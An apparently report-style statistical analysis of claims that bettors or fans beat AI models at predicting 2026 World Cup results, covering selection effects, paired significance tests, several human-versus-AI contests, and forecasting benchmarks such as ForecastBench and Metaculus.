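Profit also depends heavily on luck. In the earlier example, with odds of 1.80 and a 53.2% chance of winning, users who bet the same amount on each of 104 such matches will lose money on average. But a user needs only 58 wins to make a profit, and about a third of users will get them. A company with 1,000 such customers could publicise more than 300 who made a profit.

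### Users who stay because they win

The announcement was about the "most active" users. If the company measured activity over the whole tournament, early results could have affected who qualified, since people who win their first bets may be more likely to keep playing.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose every user has a 60% chance of being right in each match and predicts the first 24 matches, one round of group games. Those who get at least 15 right, about half the users, continue to the end, and the rest give up. The users who continue are no more skilled than the others, but on average they got 68% of the first 24 matches right. In the remaining 80 matches they return to 60%, so they finish with an average of 64.4 correct picks out of 104. If everyone had continued, the average would have been 62.4.

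Two extra correct picks can matter, because only three matches separated the best and worst of the four models in Ding and colleagues' study. The advantage would be larger if unlucky users kept dropping out after later rounds.

Selection could also have the opposite effect. Some gamblers bet more after a loss to try to win the money back, so a list of the most active users would include many people with poor results. Without data on the users, nobody can tell which effect was stronger. The company could avoid both by choosing the most active users based on their bets before the tournament and keeping all of them in the results until it ends.

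### Choosing the matches

Bettors can skip any match they find difficult, but a researcher usually asks a chatbot about all of them. Skipping difficult matches can raise a hit rate a lot. WorldCupArena tested 13 systems, which were right in 75.5% of matches where the betting market gave one outcome at least a 65% chance, but in only 55.4% of matches where no outcome had more than a 50% chance.

A user who is exactly as accurate as those systems in both kinds of match would have an expected hit rate of about 71% when betting on 40 of the one-sided matches and 12 of the balanced ones. An equally accurate user who bets on equal numbers of each would average about 65%, only because that set of matches is harder to predict.

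The choice of round can have the same effect. WorldCup Arena (six models), by Zhenran Wang and colleagues, reports that the bookmaker's favourite won 13 of the 16 matches in the round of 32 within 90 minutes. The favourite won none of the tournament's last four matches. Someone who backed every favourite in the round of 32 and then stopped would have been right 81% of the time.

Researchers can run into this problem too. Zhaokai Wang and colleagues call their comparison with fans and betting markets only descriptive, partly because the records do not all cover the same matches. Their best system had a hit rate of 70.7%, one percentage point higher than the fans' rate. That figure cannot come from all 104 matches, because 73 correct picks would be 70.2% and 74 would be 71.2%. A few missing matches could easily reverse a one-point lead.

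The remedy is to compare each user with the model only on matches that both predicted. The user can still choose easy matches, but the model is then scored on the same ones.

### The best of many

A large group has a better chance than a small one of producing an exceptional score. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a 60% chance of being right in each of 104 matches, and all their picks are independent. The expected score of the best entrant is approximately:

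Best score = n × p + c × √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of matches and p is the chance of being right. The first part is the average score, 62.4. The square root is the standard deviation, about 5.0, which measures how far scores typically fall from the average. The value of c depends on the number of entrants and is about 3.24 for 1,000 and 1.27 for six.

The best of the 1,000 users can therefore expect to get about 79 matches right and the best of the six models about 69, even though all 1,006 entrants have the same ability. The top 100 users would average about 71, so the humans would still beat the best model if the company used that group's average instead of a single champion's score. At the next tournament, all the entrants, including these top users, could again expect to get about 62 right.

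In real contests the effect is smaller because people often make the same picks. If everyone backs the favourite in the same 90 matches, and users choose for themselves only in the other 14, with a 40% chance of being right each time, the best of 1,000 users will finish about six matches above the average instead of 16. That user's lead over the best of six models with the same chances falls from ten matches to between three and four.

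In Ding and colleagues' study, ChatGPT and Grok picked the same outcome in all 104 matches, so entering both gave the AI side no better chance of a high hit rate than entering one.

AIWC26 had the opposite imbalance, with five AI models against one fan. If all six had been equally good and had made their picks independently, the best model would have finished about five matches ahead of the fan, on average, over 72 matches, compared with its actual lead of seven. In another contest at the same World Cup, a tiler beat every AI, and there too the number of people who entered matters as much as the winning score.

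### The margin of error

Suppose a company chose its entrants fairly and they all predicted every match. Their hit rates would still depend partly on luck. The usual 95% margin of error for a hit rate is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A hit rate of 64% over 104 matches has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 104), or about 9 percentage points either way, so the forecaster's long-run hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 73%. All six models in WorldCup Arena have hit rates within that range, and so does always picking the favourite.

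The blogger Doug Belshaw applied a similar calculation to AIWC26 in *Using AI to predict the outcome of World Cup games* (2026). He doubted that the differences between the seven entrants were statistically significant, so he asked a chatbot. It compared the top entrant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the bottom two, GPT-5.5 and the fan (65% against 56% over 72 matches).

The p-value was about 0.23, meaning that two equally good forecasters would differ by at least this much about 23% of the time. Researchers usually treat a difference as significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. Belshaw concluded that readers might as well look at the FIFA rankings, which is reasonable given that the Ranking Bot got 45 outcomes right.

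The chatbot's arithmetic is correct, but it used a test meant for comparing predictions on two separate sets of matches. The AIWC26 entrants all predicted the same 72 matches, and a test that accounts for this can detect smaller differences.

### Testing predictions of the same matches

Only the matches that one forecaster got right and the other got wrong give information about which of them is better. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses just those matches. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe it in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* as the standard test for comparing the accuracy of two AI systems on the same questions.

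*How the five AIs actually did* lists every model's predictions, so anyone can work out the test for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

| | GPT-5.5 right | GPT-5.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 right | 38 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrong | 2 | 23 |

Claude's seven-match lead comes from the 11 matches that only one of them got right. If b is the number that only Claude got right and c the number that only GPT-5.5 got right, the test statistic is:

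χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

This is 7² / 11, or 4.45, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.035. But the formula is an approximation that works poorly with so few matches. A common correction, used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This gives 6² / 11, or 3.27, and a p-value of about 0.07.

An exact probability calculation is better with small numbers. If the two models were equally good, each of the 11 matches would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, would be 134 in 2,048, or 0.065.

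The choice between the approximate and exact versions of the test can matter even with a large sample. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which two language models answered the same 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, which fall on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold.

For AIWC26, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.065 for the difference between Claude and GPT-5.5, which is stronger evidence of a difference than the 0.23 from Belshaw's check. Much of the difference between the models came from GPT-5.5's incorrect draw predictions, as it predicted 1–1 in eight of the nine matches that only Claude got right.

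However, both p-values are too low in one respect, because Belshaw's chatbot compared the best and worst of seven entrants after seeing the table. The most extreme of the 21 possible pairs tends to show a larger gap than a pair chosen beforehand. If all seven entrants were equally good, and each pair differed about as often as Claude and GPT-5.5 did, the winner would still finish about six matches ahead of last place on average. The actual gap was seven, so Belshaw's conclusion holds.

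GPT-5.5 and the fan had the same score, but the evidence that Claude was better than the fan may be weaker than the evidence that it was better than GPT-5.5. The fan predicted 24 draws and several bold upsets, so his correct picks probably overlapped less with Claude's. If Claude alone had been right in 17 matches and the fan alone in 10, Claude would still lead by seven, but the p-value would be about 0.25. Comparing people with chatbots therefore requires the picks for each match, not just the hit rates.

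WorldCup Arena, a study of six models by Zhenran Wang and colleagues, also used a paired comparison, but of points instead of correct outcomes. Claude scored 22 more match points than GPT. When the researchers resampled the 104 matches, the 95% interval for that difference ran from −49 to +94. Claude's largest lead, 69 points over Gemini, also had an interval that included zero (−6 to +148).

### How many matches it takes

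Before a contest begins, an organiser can calculate how many matches it needs to detect a gap of a given size with a given probability. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that a real gap of that size would produce a significant result four times out of five.

If users and models predict separate sets of matches, the number needed on each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / d²

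The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The two sides' hit rates are p₁ and p₂, and d is the gap between them. For hit rates of 65% and 62%, d is 0.03 and the formula gives about 4,000 matches for each side, or almost 39 World Cups.

Predicting the same matches makes the task easier:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d²

Here q is the share of matches that exactly one side gets right, which was 15% for Claude and GPT-5.5 in AIWC26. At that rate, and with the same 3-point gap, the contest needs about 1,300 shared matches, or 12 to 13 World Cups. Kotawala found a similar saving in 40 comparisons between language models, where paired tests typically needed less than half as many questions as unpaired ones.

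The formula can also be turned around to find the smallest gap that a contest of a given size can reliably detect:

Smallest gap ≈ 2.80 × √(q / n)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions about videos, uses this version. It notes that a smaller gap is enough to distinguish two systems when they rarely disagree. For 104 matches and a q of 15%, the smallest distinguishable gap is almost 11 percentage points. The best and worst models in WorldCup Arena were less than 5 points apart.

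A smaller gap can be detected, but usually not from one World Cup. Suppose the users' true accuracy is 3 percentage points higher than a chatbot's, and exactly one side is right in 16 of the 104 matches. The users would be expected to win about 60% of those 16. They would finish ahead in 72% of tournaments, level in 14% and behind in 14%.

To reach a p-value below 0.05, the users would have to win at least 13 of the 16 matches, which would happen in only about 7% of tournaments. They would then lead by at least ten matches, three or more times their true advantage. Card and colleagues warn that when a test in AI research is too small, its significant results tend to exaggerate the real difference, and people are most likely to publish those results.

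Adding more users gives a more precise average for the users at this tournament, but it adds no matches on which to compare them with AI. If 10,000 people predict all 104 matches, they make more than a million predictions, yet a single upset can make most of those people wrong about that match. In AIWC26, all five models and the Ranking Bot predicted that Belgium would win its three group matches. Belgium drew two of them, which produced 12 wrong predictions.

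### A contest that would settle the claim

To test the claim properly, 1xBet Kazakhstan would have to choose the entrants before the tournament. It could take the 1,000 customers who placed the most football bets between January and May, and count all of them even if they later lost interest. It would also have to name the exact AI models and their settings, and state whether it was testing the average user, the most popular pick, the best individuals or profit. To test the best individuals, it could select them by their results in one competition and score them in the next.

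Everyone would predict the 90-minute result of every match, with a draw as an option. Users would enter these picks separately from their bets. If someone missed a match, the organiser could fill in the bookmaker's favourite, which would remove most of the advantage of skipping difficult games.

The users and the models would need the same deadline. In WorldCupArena (13 systems), the organisers saved the models' forecasts 24 hours before kick-off, while the fans only had to predict before the match began, so the fans could have had almost a day of extra news. The contest could instead give both sides the same window before each match, as WorldCup Arena (six models) did for its models. Since the users would see the odds, the models should see them too. The contest should also include a third entrant that always picks the favourite.

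Afterwards, the organiser would publish every entrant's results, including those of users who did badly and models that did well. It would also publish the picks for each match, without users' names, so that others could repeat the paired test.

Even this contest could detect only a large gap at a single World Cup. Club football is more practical for detecting a gap of 3 points, because Europe's five biggest leagues play 1,752 matches in a season and the calculation above requires about 1,300.

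1xBet Kazakhstan could still make a better comparison for the 2026 World Cup with the records it already has. Ding and colleagues have released all 416 forecasts that their four models made about 24 hours before kick-off. The company could choose users by their activity before 11 June and count only the bets they placed by the same deadline. For each model, it could then publish the number of matches that only the users' most popular pick got right and the number that only the model got right.

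## Other contests between people and AI at the same World Cup

Several other organisers compared people with AI during the 2026 World Cup, with mixed results. In a Chinese contest with tens of millions of users, AI models beat the average person by about seven percentage points. In an academic benchmark, a panel of football fans did better than 12 of the 13 AI systems. In a study of short passages of play, people did much better than the best model.

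The first two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Chinese organisers averaged the scores of individual people, while the academic researchers combined the fans' picks into one prediction per match.

### The Lenovo–Migu contest

Lenovo, FIFA's technology partner, and Migu, which broadcast the tournament in mainland China, ran a contest between the public and 12 Chinese AI models. The models were DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, Zhipu, StepFun, Baidu's ERNIE, Tencent's Hunyuan, iFlytek's Spark, SenseTime's Raccoon, China Mobile's Jiutian and Lenovo's Tianxi. Migu belongs to China Mobile, so each organiser had a stake in one of the models.

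Before the first match, the models predicted which 32 teams would reach the knockout rounds. They then predicted the outcome and score of every match. Users answered the same questions and could enter their picks in the last 15 minutes before kick-off, according to Migu's press release *Migu Introduces an AI-Powered FIFA World Cup Experience* (PR Newswire, 2026).

*12大AI集体预测世界杯* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that the contest opened on 28 May and had attracted more than 25 million users a month later. The final total was over 42 million according to 人民日报 (People's Daily, 2026), but 35 million according to Migu's press release. One match drew predictions from more than 7 million people. Most users probably predicted only some of the 104 matches.

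In the final figures, the models predicted 805 of 1,248 outcomes correctly (64.5%), while the average user got about 56.8% right. Jiutian and Qwen tied for first among the models, each with 72 of 104 correct (69.2%).

| Point in the tournament | AI models | Average user |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | 43.8% | 54.4% |
| After 66 matches | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| After 100 matches | 65.7% | 58.9% |
| After 104 matches | 64.5% | 56.8% |

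The users' early lead was based on very few matches. The models' rate of 43.8% is consistent with 12 models getting 21 of 48 picks right over four matches, or 42 of 96 over eight. The models overtook the users on 18 June, and their lead stayed at around seven points from late June to the end, so it did not come from one lucky round.

The users' average fell by 2.1 points over the last four matches. If every match counted equally, users would have been right only about 4% of the time in those four, which is hard to believe because both semi-final winners, Spain and Argentina, were among the users' six most popular picks for the title. The organisers more likely averaged over all picks, which gives extra weight to late matches with large audiences.

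The models got 17 of their 48 picks (35%) right in those last four matches. If users did equally well and every match had the same weight, their final average would be 58.0%, close to the figure of roughly 58% in Migu's press release. The models' lead would then be 6.5 points instead of 7.7.

### Draws and the early human lead

刘 attributes the models' recovery to information that built up during the tournament, such as form, line-ups and the situation in each group. The timing of draws is another possible explanation. 凤凰网科技 reported that nine early group matches were drawn and that the models got only about 3 of their 108 picks for those matches right.

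Over the first 100 matches, the models were right in 81.0% of their picks for the 76 matches with a winner and 17.0% of their picks for the 24 draws. A cluster of draws would therefore have lowered their hit rate however much they knew about the teams. But they improved on draws after the nine early ones, getting about a quarter of their picks right for the other 15, so better information may have helped too.

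All 12 models were wrong on 15 of the first 100 matches, 11 of them draws. All 36 of their picks for the matches in which Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil went out were wrong. In a large crowd, some users will pick the draw or the outsider in any match, so the average user earns some credit even when the favourite fails. But those picks lower the crowd's average when the favourite wins, which happens more often.

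Jiutian was the only model to predict a draw between the Netherlands and Japan, according to another Migu press release, PR Newswire's *Migu and Lenovo Turn World Cup Predictions into a Human vs. AI* (2026). The release, from 9 July, presents this as a sign that Jiutian is better at predicting draws and upsets, but a few selected examples in a sister company's press release are not much evidence of that. Jiutian led the table after 100 matches with 71 correct outcomes, but got only one of the last four right.

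### How much the models differed

The models differed more from each other in accuracy than the average model did from the average user. 钛媒体's *AI预测世界杯小组赛* found from Migu's data that Hunyuan and Jiutian correctly predicted 68.1% of the 72 group matches, and StepFun only 43.1%. The average user was right in 54.6%, so an organiser who had tested StepFun alone could have announced a clear human victory.

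People's Daily reported that StepFun also revised its predictions more than 200 times. Li Li, Migu's general manager, said people were less inclined to change their minds because they were emotionally attached to their picks. But StepFun's results suggest that revising often is not an advantage in itself.

Kimi could use up to 300 AI agents (programs that each handle part of a task) to study tactics, injuries, weather and betting odds. It produced a 224-page forecast and correctly named 26 of the 32 teams that reached the knockout rounds, slightly below the 12 models' average of 26.7.

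Zeng Xiaojian, an AI executive interviewed by 钛媒体, thought the models mostly reword what football commentators have already written, and that this explains why their picks are so similar. He thought the best method was to calculate probabilities with a statistical model and have an LLM explain them, but doubted that most companies would do this much work for a marketing campaign.

### The tiler from Chongqing

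The best-known human result came from a 29-year-old tiler named Li. Before the tournament he named 31 of the 32 teams that reached the knockout rounds, missing only Cape Verde. Hunyuan was the best model with 29 correct teams, and StepFun was last with 24.

The organisers put the chance of Li's result at about 1 in 181 million, under simplified assumptions. Counting the possible lists gives the same number. With two or three teams advancing from each group, there are about 42 billion possible sets of 32 qualifiers, and 232 of them differ from the real set by one team. Dividing 42 billion by 232 gives about 181 million.

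This calculation treats every set as equally likely, so it gives Spain the same chance of advancing as the weakest team, which is not how anyone who follows football picks. Random guessing would get about 21 teams right on average, over five fewer than the models got right.

Suppose instead that an entrant has a 97% chance of being right about each of 20 strong teams and a 60% chance for each of the other 12. This entrant would get 26.6 right on average, almost the same as the models, and would get 31 or more right about 1% of the time if the chances were independent. The real chance was probably lower, because entrants tended to miss the same surprise teams, but still far higher than 1 in 181 million.

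Li later predicted that Argentina would beat Cape Verde, which was the obvious pick, and that Spain, a favourite in many forecasts, would win the title. He may well know football better than most people, but he became known only because his list of predictions was the best of an enormous number.

The models' title picks were less successful. Five of the 12 chose Brazil, four France, two Argentina and only one Spain. None chose England, which reached the semi-finals.

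### WorldCupArena and its panel of fans

WorldCupArena, which covered 13 AI systems, followed a stricter procedure. Zhaokai Wang and colleagues saved every AI forecast 24 hours before kick-off. Nine of the systems received the same package of squads, recent form, statistics, news and available betting odds, and could not search the web. The other four received only the fixture and had to find their own evidence.

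Each system forecast the match's result, score, line-ups, scorers and cards, as well as statistics such as possession and corners. Before the tournament, each system also predicted the group tables, the bracket and the champion. Four of the 13 systems picked Spain as champion, and two of those four named Argentina as the other finalist.

The human prediction was the most common pick in an internal fan group of 152 users, so it did not represent the general public. The researchers compared the fans' and AI systems' predictions with odds from the bookmaker BetVictor and prices on Polymarket.

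| Forecaster | Matches | Correct outcomes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 with search | 58 | 41 | 70.7% |
| Fans' most common pick | 94 | 65.5 | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 without search | 95 | 65 | 68.4% |
| BetVictor's favourite | 104 | 71 | 68.3% |
| Polymarket's favourite | 104 | 68 | 65.4% |

The half comes from tied picks. The 13 systems had an average hit rate of 65.6%, four points below the fans' rate, and the best system beat the fans by one point.

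That one-point difference means very little. The researchers scored Claude with search on only 58 matches because they left out failed calls and invalid answers instead of counting them as wrong. With one more mistake, Claude's rate would have been 69.0%, below the fans'. The margin of error on 58 matches is about 12 percentage points either way.

The fans' lead over BetVictor is just as fragile, because they have no score for ten matches. If they had been right in five of those ten, their rate over the whole tournament would have been 67.8%, slightly below BetVictor's.

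The researchers counted goals scored in extra time when they scored BetVictor's favourites. That probably explains why those favourites did better than the 64.4% that Zhenran Wang and colleagues reported for the bookmaker's favourite in WorldCup Arena, which included six models.

### Credit for a score that is nearly right

Zhaokai Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the best system barely improved on the fans and the odds in hit rate. They report a clearer advantage on their Scoreline measure, which gives partial credit for predicting a score close to the real one. An exact score earns 100 points. Any other prediction earns:

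Score = 45 × R + 25 × (1 − d/5) + 20 × (1 − t/6) + 10 × (1 − g/8)

R is 1 if the predicted outcome is right and 0 if it is wrong. The errors in the goal difference, the total number of goals and the goals of each team are d, t and g, and no part of the formula can fall below zero. A prediction of 2–1 earns about 90 points if the match ends 3–1 and about 45 if it ends 1–1.

Claude with search scored 68.49 on this measure, compared with 53.40 for the fans and 53.35 for BetVictor. The researchers stretched these display scores to make small differences easier to see. Reversing their formula gives raw averages of about 73.8 for Claude and 70.6 for both the fans and BetVictor, so Claude's 15-point lead is about 3 points on the original scale. The scores again cover different sets of matches.

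Claude with search predicted the exact score in 10 of its 58 matches (17.2%), BetVictor in 17 of 104 (16.3%) and the fans in 15.6% of theirs. The fans again did better than the average system, which got 12.6% right. The models' rate in the Chinese contest was almost the same, at 12.1%.

### What search did to the overall scores

The benchmark's overall score weights forecasts of the match result and score at 40%, players at 20%, events at 15%, match statistics at 15% and the course of the tournament at 10%. The researchers tested three models both with the prepared package and with the models' own web search.

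| Model | Hit rate with package | Hit rate with search | Overall score with package | Overall score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.4% | 70.7% | 33.76 | 31.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.7% | 68.0% | 29.91 | 28.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.8% | 63.5% | 23.69 | 26.11 |

All three models had a higher hit rate with search, but the overall scores of Claude and GPT-5.4 fell. The overall scores are also stretched for display. On the original scale, no model's score changed by as much as one point out of 100.

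These results are weak evidence about the value of current information, because the versions without search already had news and odds in their package. The comparison shows only that the models could gather evidence about as useful as what the researchers had prepared. The search versions also produced fewer valid forecasts (85 against 102 for Gemini), so some of the difference in hit rate may come from which matches were counted.

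### Predicting the next few minutes

People did much better than AI at predicting the outcome of match segments lasting 3 to 15 minutes in one study. The best of the leading AI models tested was right 43% of the time, while people were right 58.9% of the time. People were also well calibrated, unlike the models. The study had not yet been formally published when Joe Wilkins (2026) described it in *Sports Journalists Asked Microsoft’s Copilot to Predict World Cup Matches*, an article for the technology site Futurism.

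This 58.9% equals the Lenovo–Migu users' average after 100 matches only by coincidence, and it cannot be compared with a hit rate for match outcomes. Whether 43% is a good score depends on how many answers the models could choose from, which Wilkins does not give.

Knowing which team is stronger helps much less in predicting a few minutes of play than in predicting a whole match. In the earlier example, a team that averages 1.6 goals to its opponent's 0.9 wins 54% of matches. If goals are equally likely throughout the match, it outscores its opponent in only about 20% of 15-minute periods, and the two teams score the same number of goals in 69% of them.

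A forecaster therefore needs to judge what is happening on the pitch, such as which side is under pressure or getting tired. People who have watched football for years are well practised at this. A chatbot predicting a whole match can do adequately with just the teams' reputations and the betting odds.

*Ball So Hard*, an earlier Futurism article by Wilkins, apparently about the same research, quotes Torresani, a member of the research team. He or she said AI was already reasonably good at describing play but did badly at everything else the study tested, including explaining events and anticipating what would come next. The study must have used models from before mid-June 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

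Wilkins's other evidence against AI is weaker. USA Today had asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to predict the scores of four matches on 15 June. Copilot picked a winner in each, and all four ended in draws. A forecaster who backed every favourite that day would also have got all four wrong. All 13 systems in WorldCupArena failed to predict one of those draws, Spain's 0–0 with Cape Verde. The betting market had given Spain an 89.1% chance of winning that match.

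### Why people win some contests and lose others

The next table compares the contests. It includes the only fan who entered AIWC26, whose score appears in *How the five AIs actually did*.

| Contest | Whose score represents people | People | AI average | Best AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo–Migu, match outcomes | The average user | 56.8% | 64.5% | 69.2% |
| AIWC26, group matches | One fan | 55.6% | 61.4% | 65.3% |
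| WorldCupArena (13 systems) | The most common pick of a fan group | 69.7% | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| Lenovo–Migu, 32 qualifiers | The best user | 31 teams | 26.7 teams | 29 teams |
| Match segments | The human participants overall | 58.9% | not given | 43% |

The AI averages for correctly predicted match outcomes are fairly similar, between 61% and 66%. The human scores vary much more, from about 56% for individual people to about 70% for the group's most common pick.

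Combining picks could produce a difference of this size even if the people in both contests were equally good at predicting. Suppose 80% of a group pick the winner of one match, 60% pick the winner of a second, and only 30% pick the winner of a third because most of them back the favourite, which loses. The average member is right 57% of the time, but the group's most common pick is right in two of the three matches, or 67%.

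The fans may also have known more about football than Migu's users. Without the average fan's hit rate, we can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of combining the picks. Migu could help answer this by publishing its users' most popular pick for every match. If those picks were right about as often as the bookmakers' favourites, the users as a group would have done as well as the models, even though individual users were well behind.

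Users could average 57% without being especially ignorant about football. Always backing the favourite would have been right in 64.4% of matches, based on the result after 90 minutes. A user who backed the favourite in five out of six matches and picked one of the other two outcomes at random in the rest would be right about 57% of the time on average. Occasionally backing a beloved team or guessing at an upset would be enough to cause that drop. Migu's users had no money at stake, so they had little reason to resist such picks.

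Late information explains less. Migu's users could choose in the last 15 minutes, when the line-ups were known, and still lost to the models. The WorldCupArena fans could also pick later than the AI systems, and beat most of those systems. The AIWC26 fan, who wrote down all his picks before the tournament, did about as well as Migu's average user. If a few extra hours of news mattered much, Migu's users should have been clearly ahead of him.

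Information from the match itself improves forecasts far more. In a separate part of WorldCupArena, three models updated their forecasts during play. They predicted the final outcome correctly in 55% to 67% of cases just before the score changed, and in 77% to 79% just after. Online bookmakers also take bets during matches. If 1xBet Kazakhstan counted those bets, its users would have had a large advantage over any pre-match forecast.

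The scoring rule cannot explain why the fans did better than Migu's users, since both contests measured hit rate. Differences in how the organisers treated extra time could change the scores by a few points, but the human scores are 13 points apart. The scoring rule matters more in explaining the tiler's success, because the organisers scored his list of qualifiers separately and singled out the best entry. The segment study used a different task, in which the models could not rely on picking the better team.

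Judging by these contests, a narrow win over typical AI models would be unremarkable if 1xBet used its customers' most popular picks. If instead its average customer beat the average model with predictions made before kick-off for all 104 matches, those customers did far better than people in either contest that scored them individually.

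## How AI and human forecasters compare outside football

In tests on politics, economics and other current events, the best AI systems were roughly level with elite human forecasters in the second half of 2026. This suggests that AI isn't bad at forecasting in general, even if betting customers can beat leading models at predicting football.

Most of the evidence comes from two projects. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs, or bots, compete with professional forecasters. The people in both projects are much more skilled at forecasting than the average user of a World Cup prediction game.

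### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia. The rest are market questions, taken from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or forecast events.

The benchmark reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions. Epoch AI explains that on this scale 100 is perfect, 50 is an uninformed guess and 0 is as wrong as possible. Entrants answer different questions, so the organisers adjust the scores for difficulty.

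In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every model tested, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. Early in 2026, the superforecasters' lead was 0.017 Brier points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

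The superforecasters still ranked first on the benchmark in early July, with an overall index of 69.3. The AI company Lightning Rod reported that its own system was fourth, with 67.7. In mid-July, the institute that runs the benchmark announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between this system and the superforecasters, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. In preliminary results on dataset questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

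The benchmark's human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. AI systems have since answered different ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. The benchmark partly offsets this problem by using the group's median forecast, which gives the humans some of the benefit of combining their views.

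Repeated entries also favour AI because, as one respondent pointed out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some system will eventually pass a fixed human score by chance. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would provide a fairer comparison.

### Beating the market price

For questions from prediction markets, the market price is a baseline similar to betting odds. A "yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a 36% chance (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). ForecastBench showed the superforecasters the market price and also shows it to the AI systems. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

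Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what an entrant would score by submitting the displayed price unchanged. The table gives the results for 11 August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

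ForecastBench's own test models did barely better than an uninformed guess when they weren't given the market price. Their forecasts improved greatly when they had the price, but copying it would have been more accurate.

Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without that correction, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly better than the price.

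Dominus argues that the uncorrected tests are fair because other people had already singled out these two entrants. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but their result rests on only 57 market questions. It is less convincing for Cassi AI, because the institute singled out its system after seeing it top the same leaderboard.

Scores on the index are also hard to compare over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' market score as 80.3 in April 2026, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. It fell because the scale depends on how difficult the whole pool of questions is.

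Some prediction-market benchmarks don't give models the market price. Li and colleagues gave six models only the wording of Polymarket questions. On the later questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, slightly better than a baseline of 0.216. That baseline is the score for giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" results. Sports was the worst category for three of the four, with scores of 0.195 to 0.205.

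The study did not compare its models with human forecasters, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025. They performed poorly when working from memory, but that is weak evidence about the systems now competing with superforecasters.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested 15 models on 208 questions from the prediction site Manifold. For a human comparison, it used the market price at each model's training cutoff and the closing price.

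Market prices are an imperfect standard. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some important areas.

### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

The Metaculus tournaments use a more up-to-date human benchmark. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a series in which developers enter bots every four months and hand-picked professionals, called Pros, answer some of the same questions. Questions in spring 2026 included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The organisers hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

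For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros, and separately those of the ten bots that did best on other questions. It then compares the two teams using a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual result to the Pros' probability. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the result a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 49% instead of 60%.

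Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, gives the scores for every season with a Pro team.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

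The gap almost disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about ±6 points. Either team could therefore be slightly better, but a gap as large as those in 2025 is very unlikely.

The best individual Pros still beat the best individual bots. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Larger teams of bots did worse than smaller ones. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, so adding weak forecasters can make a team worse.

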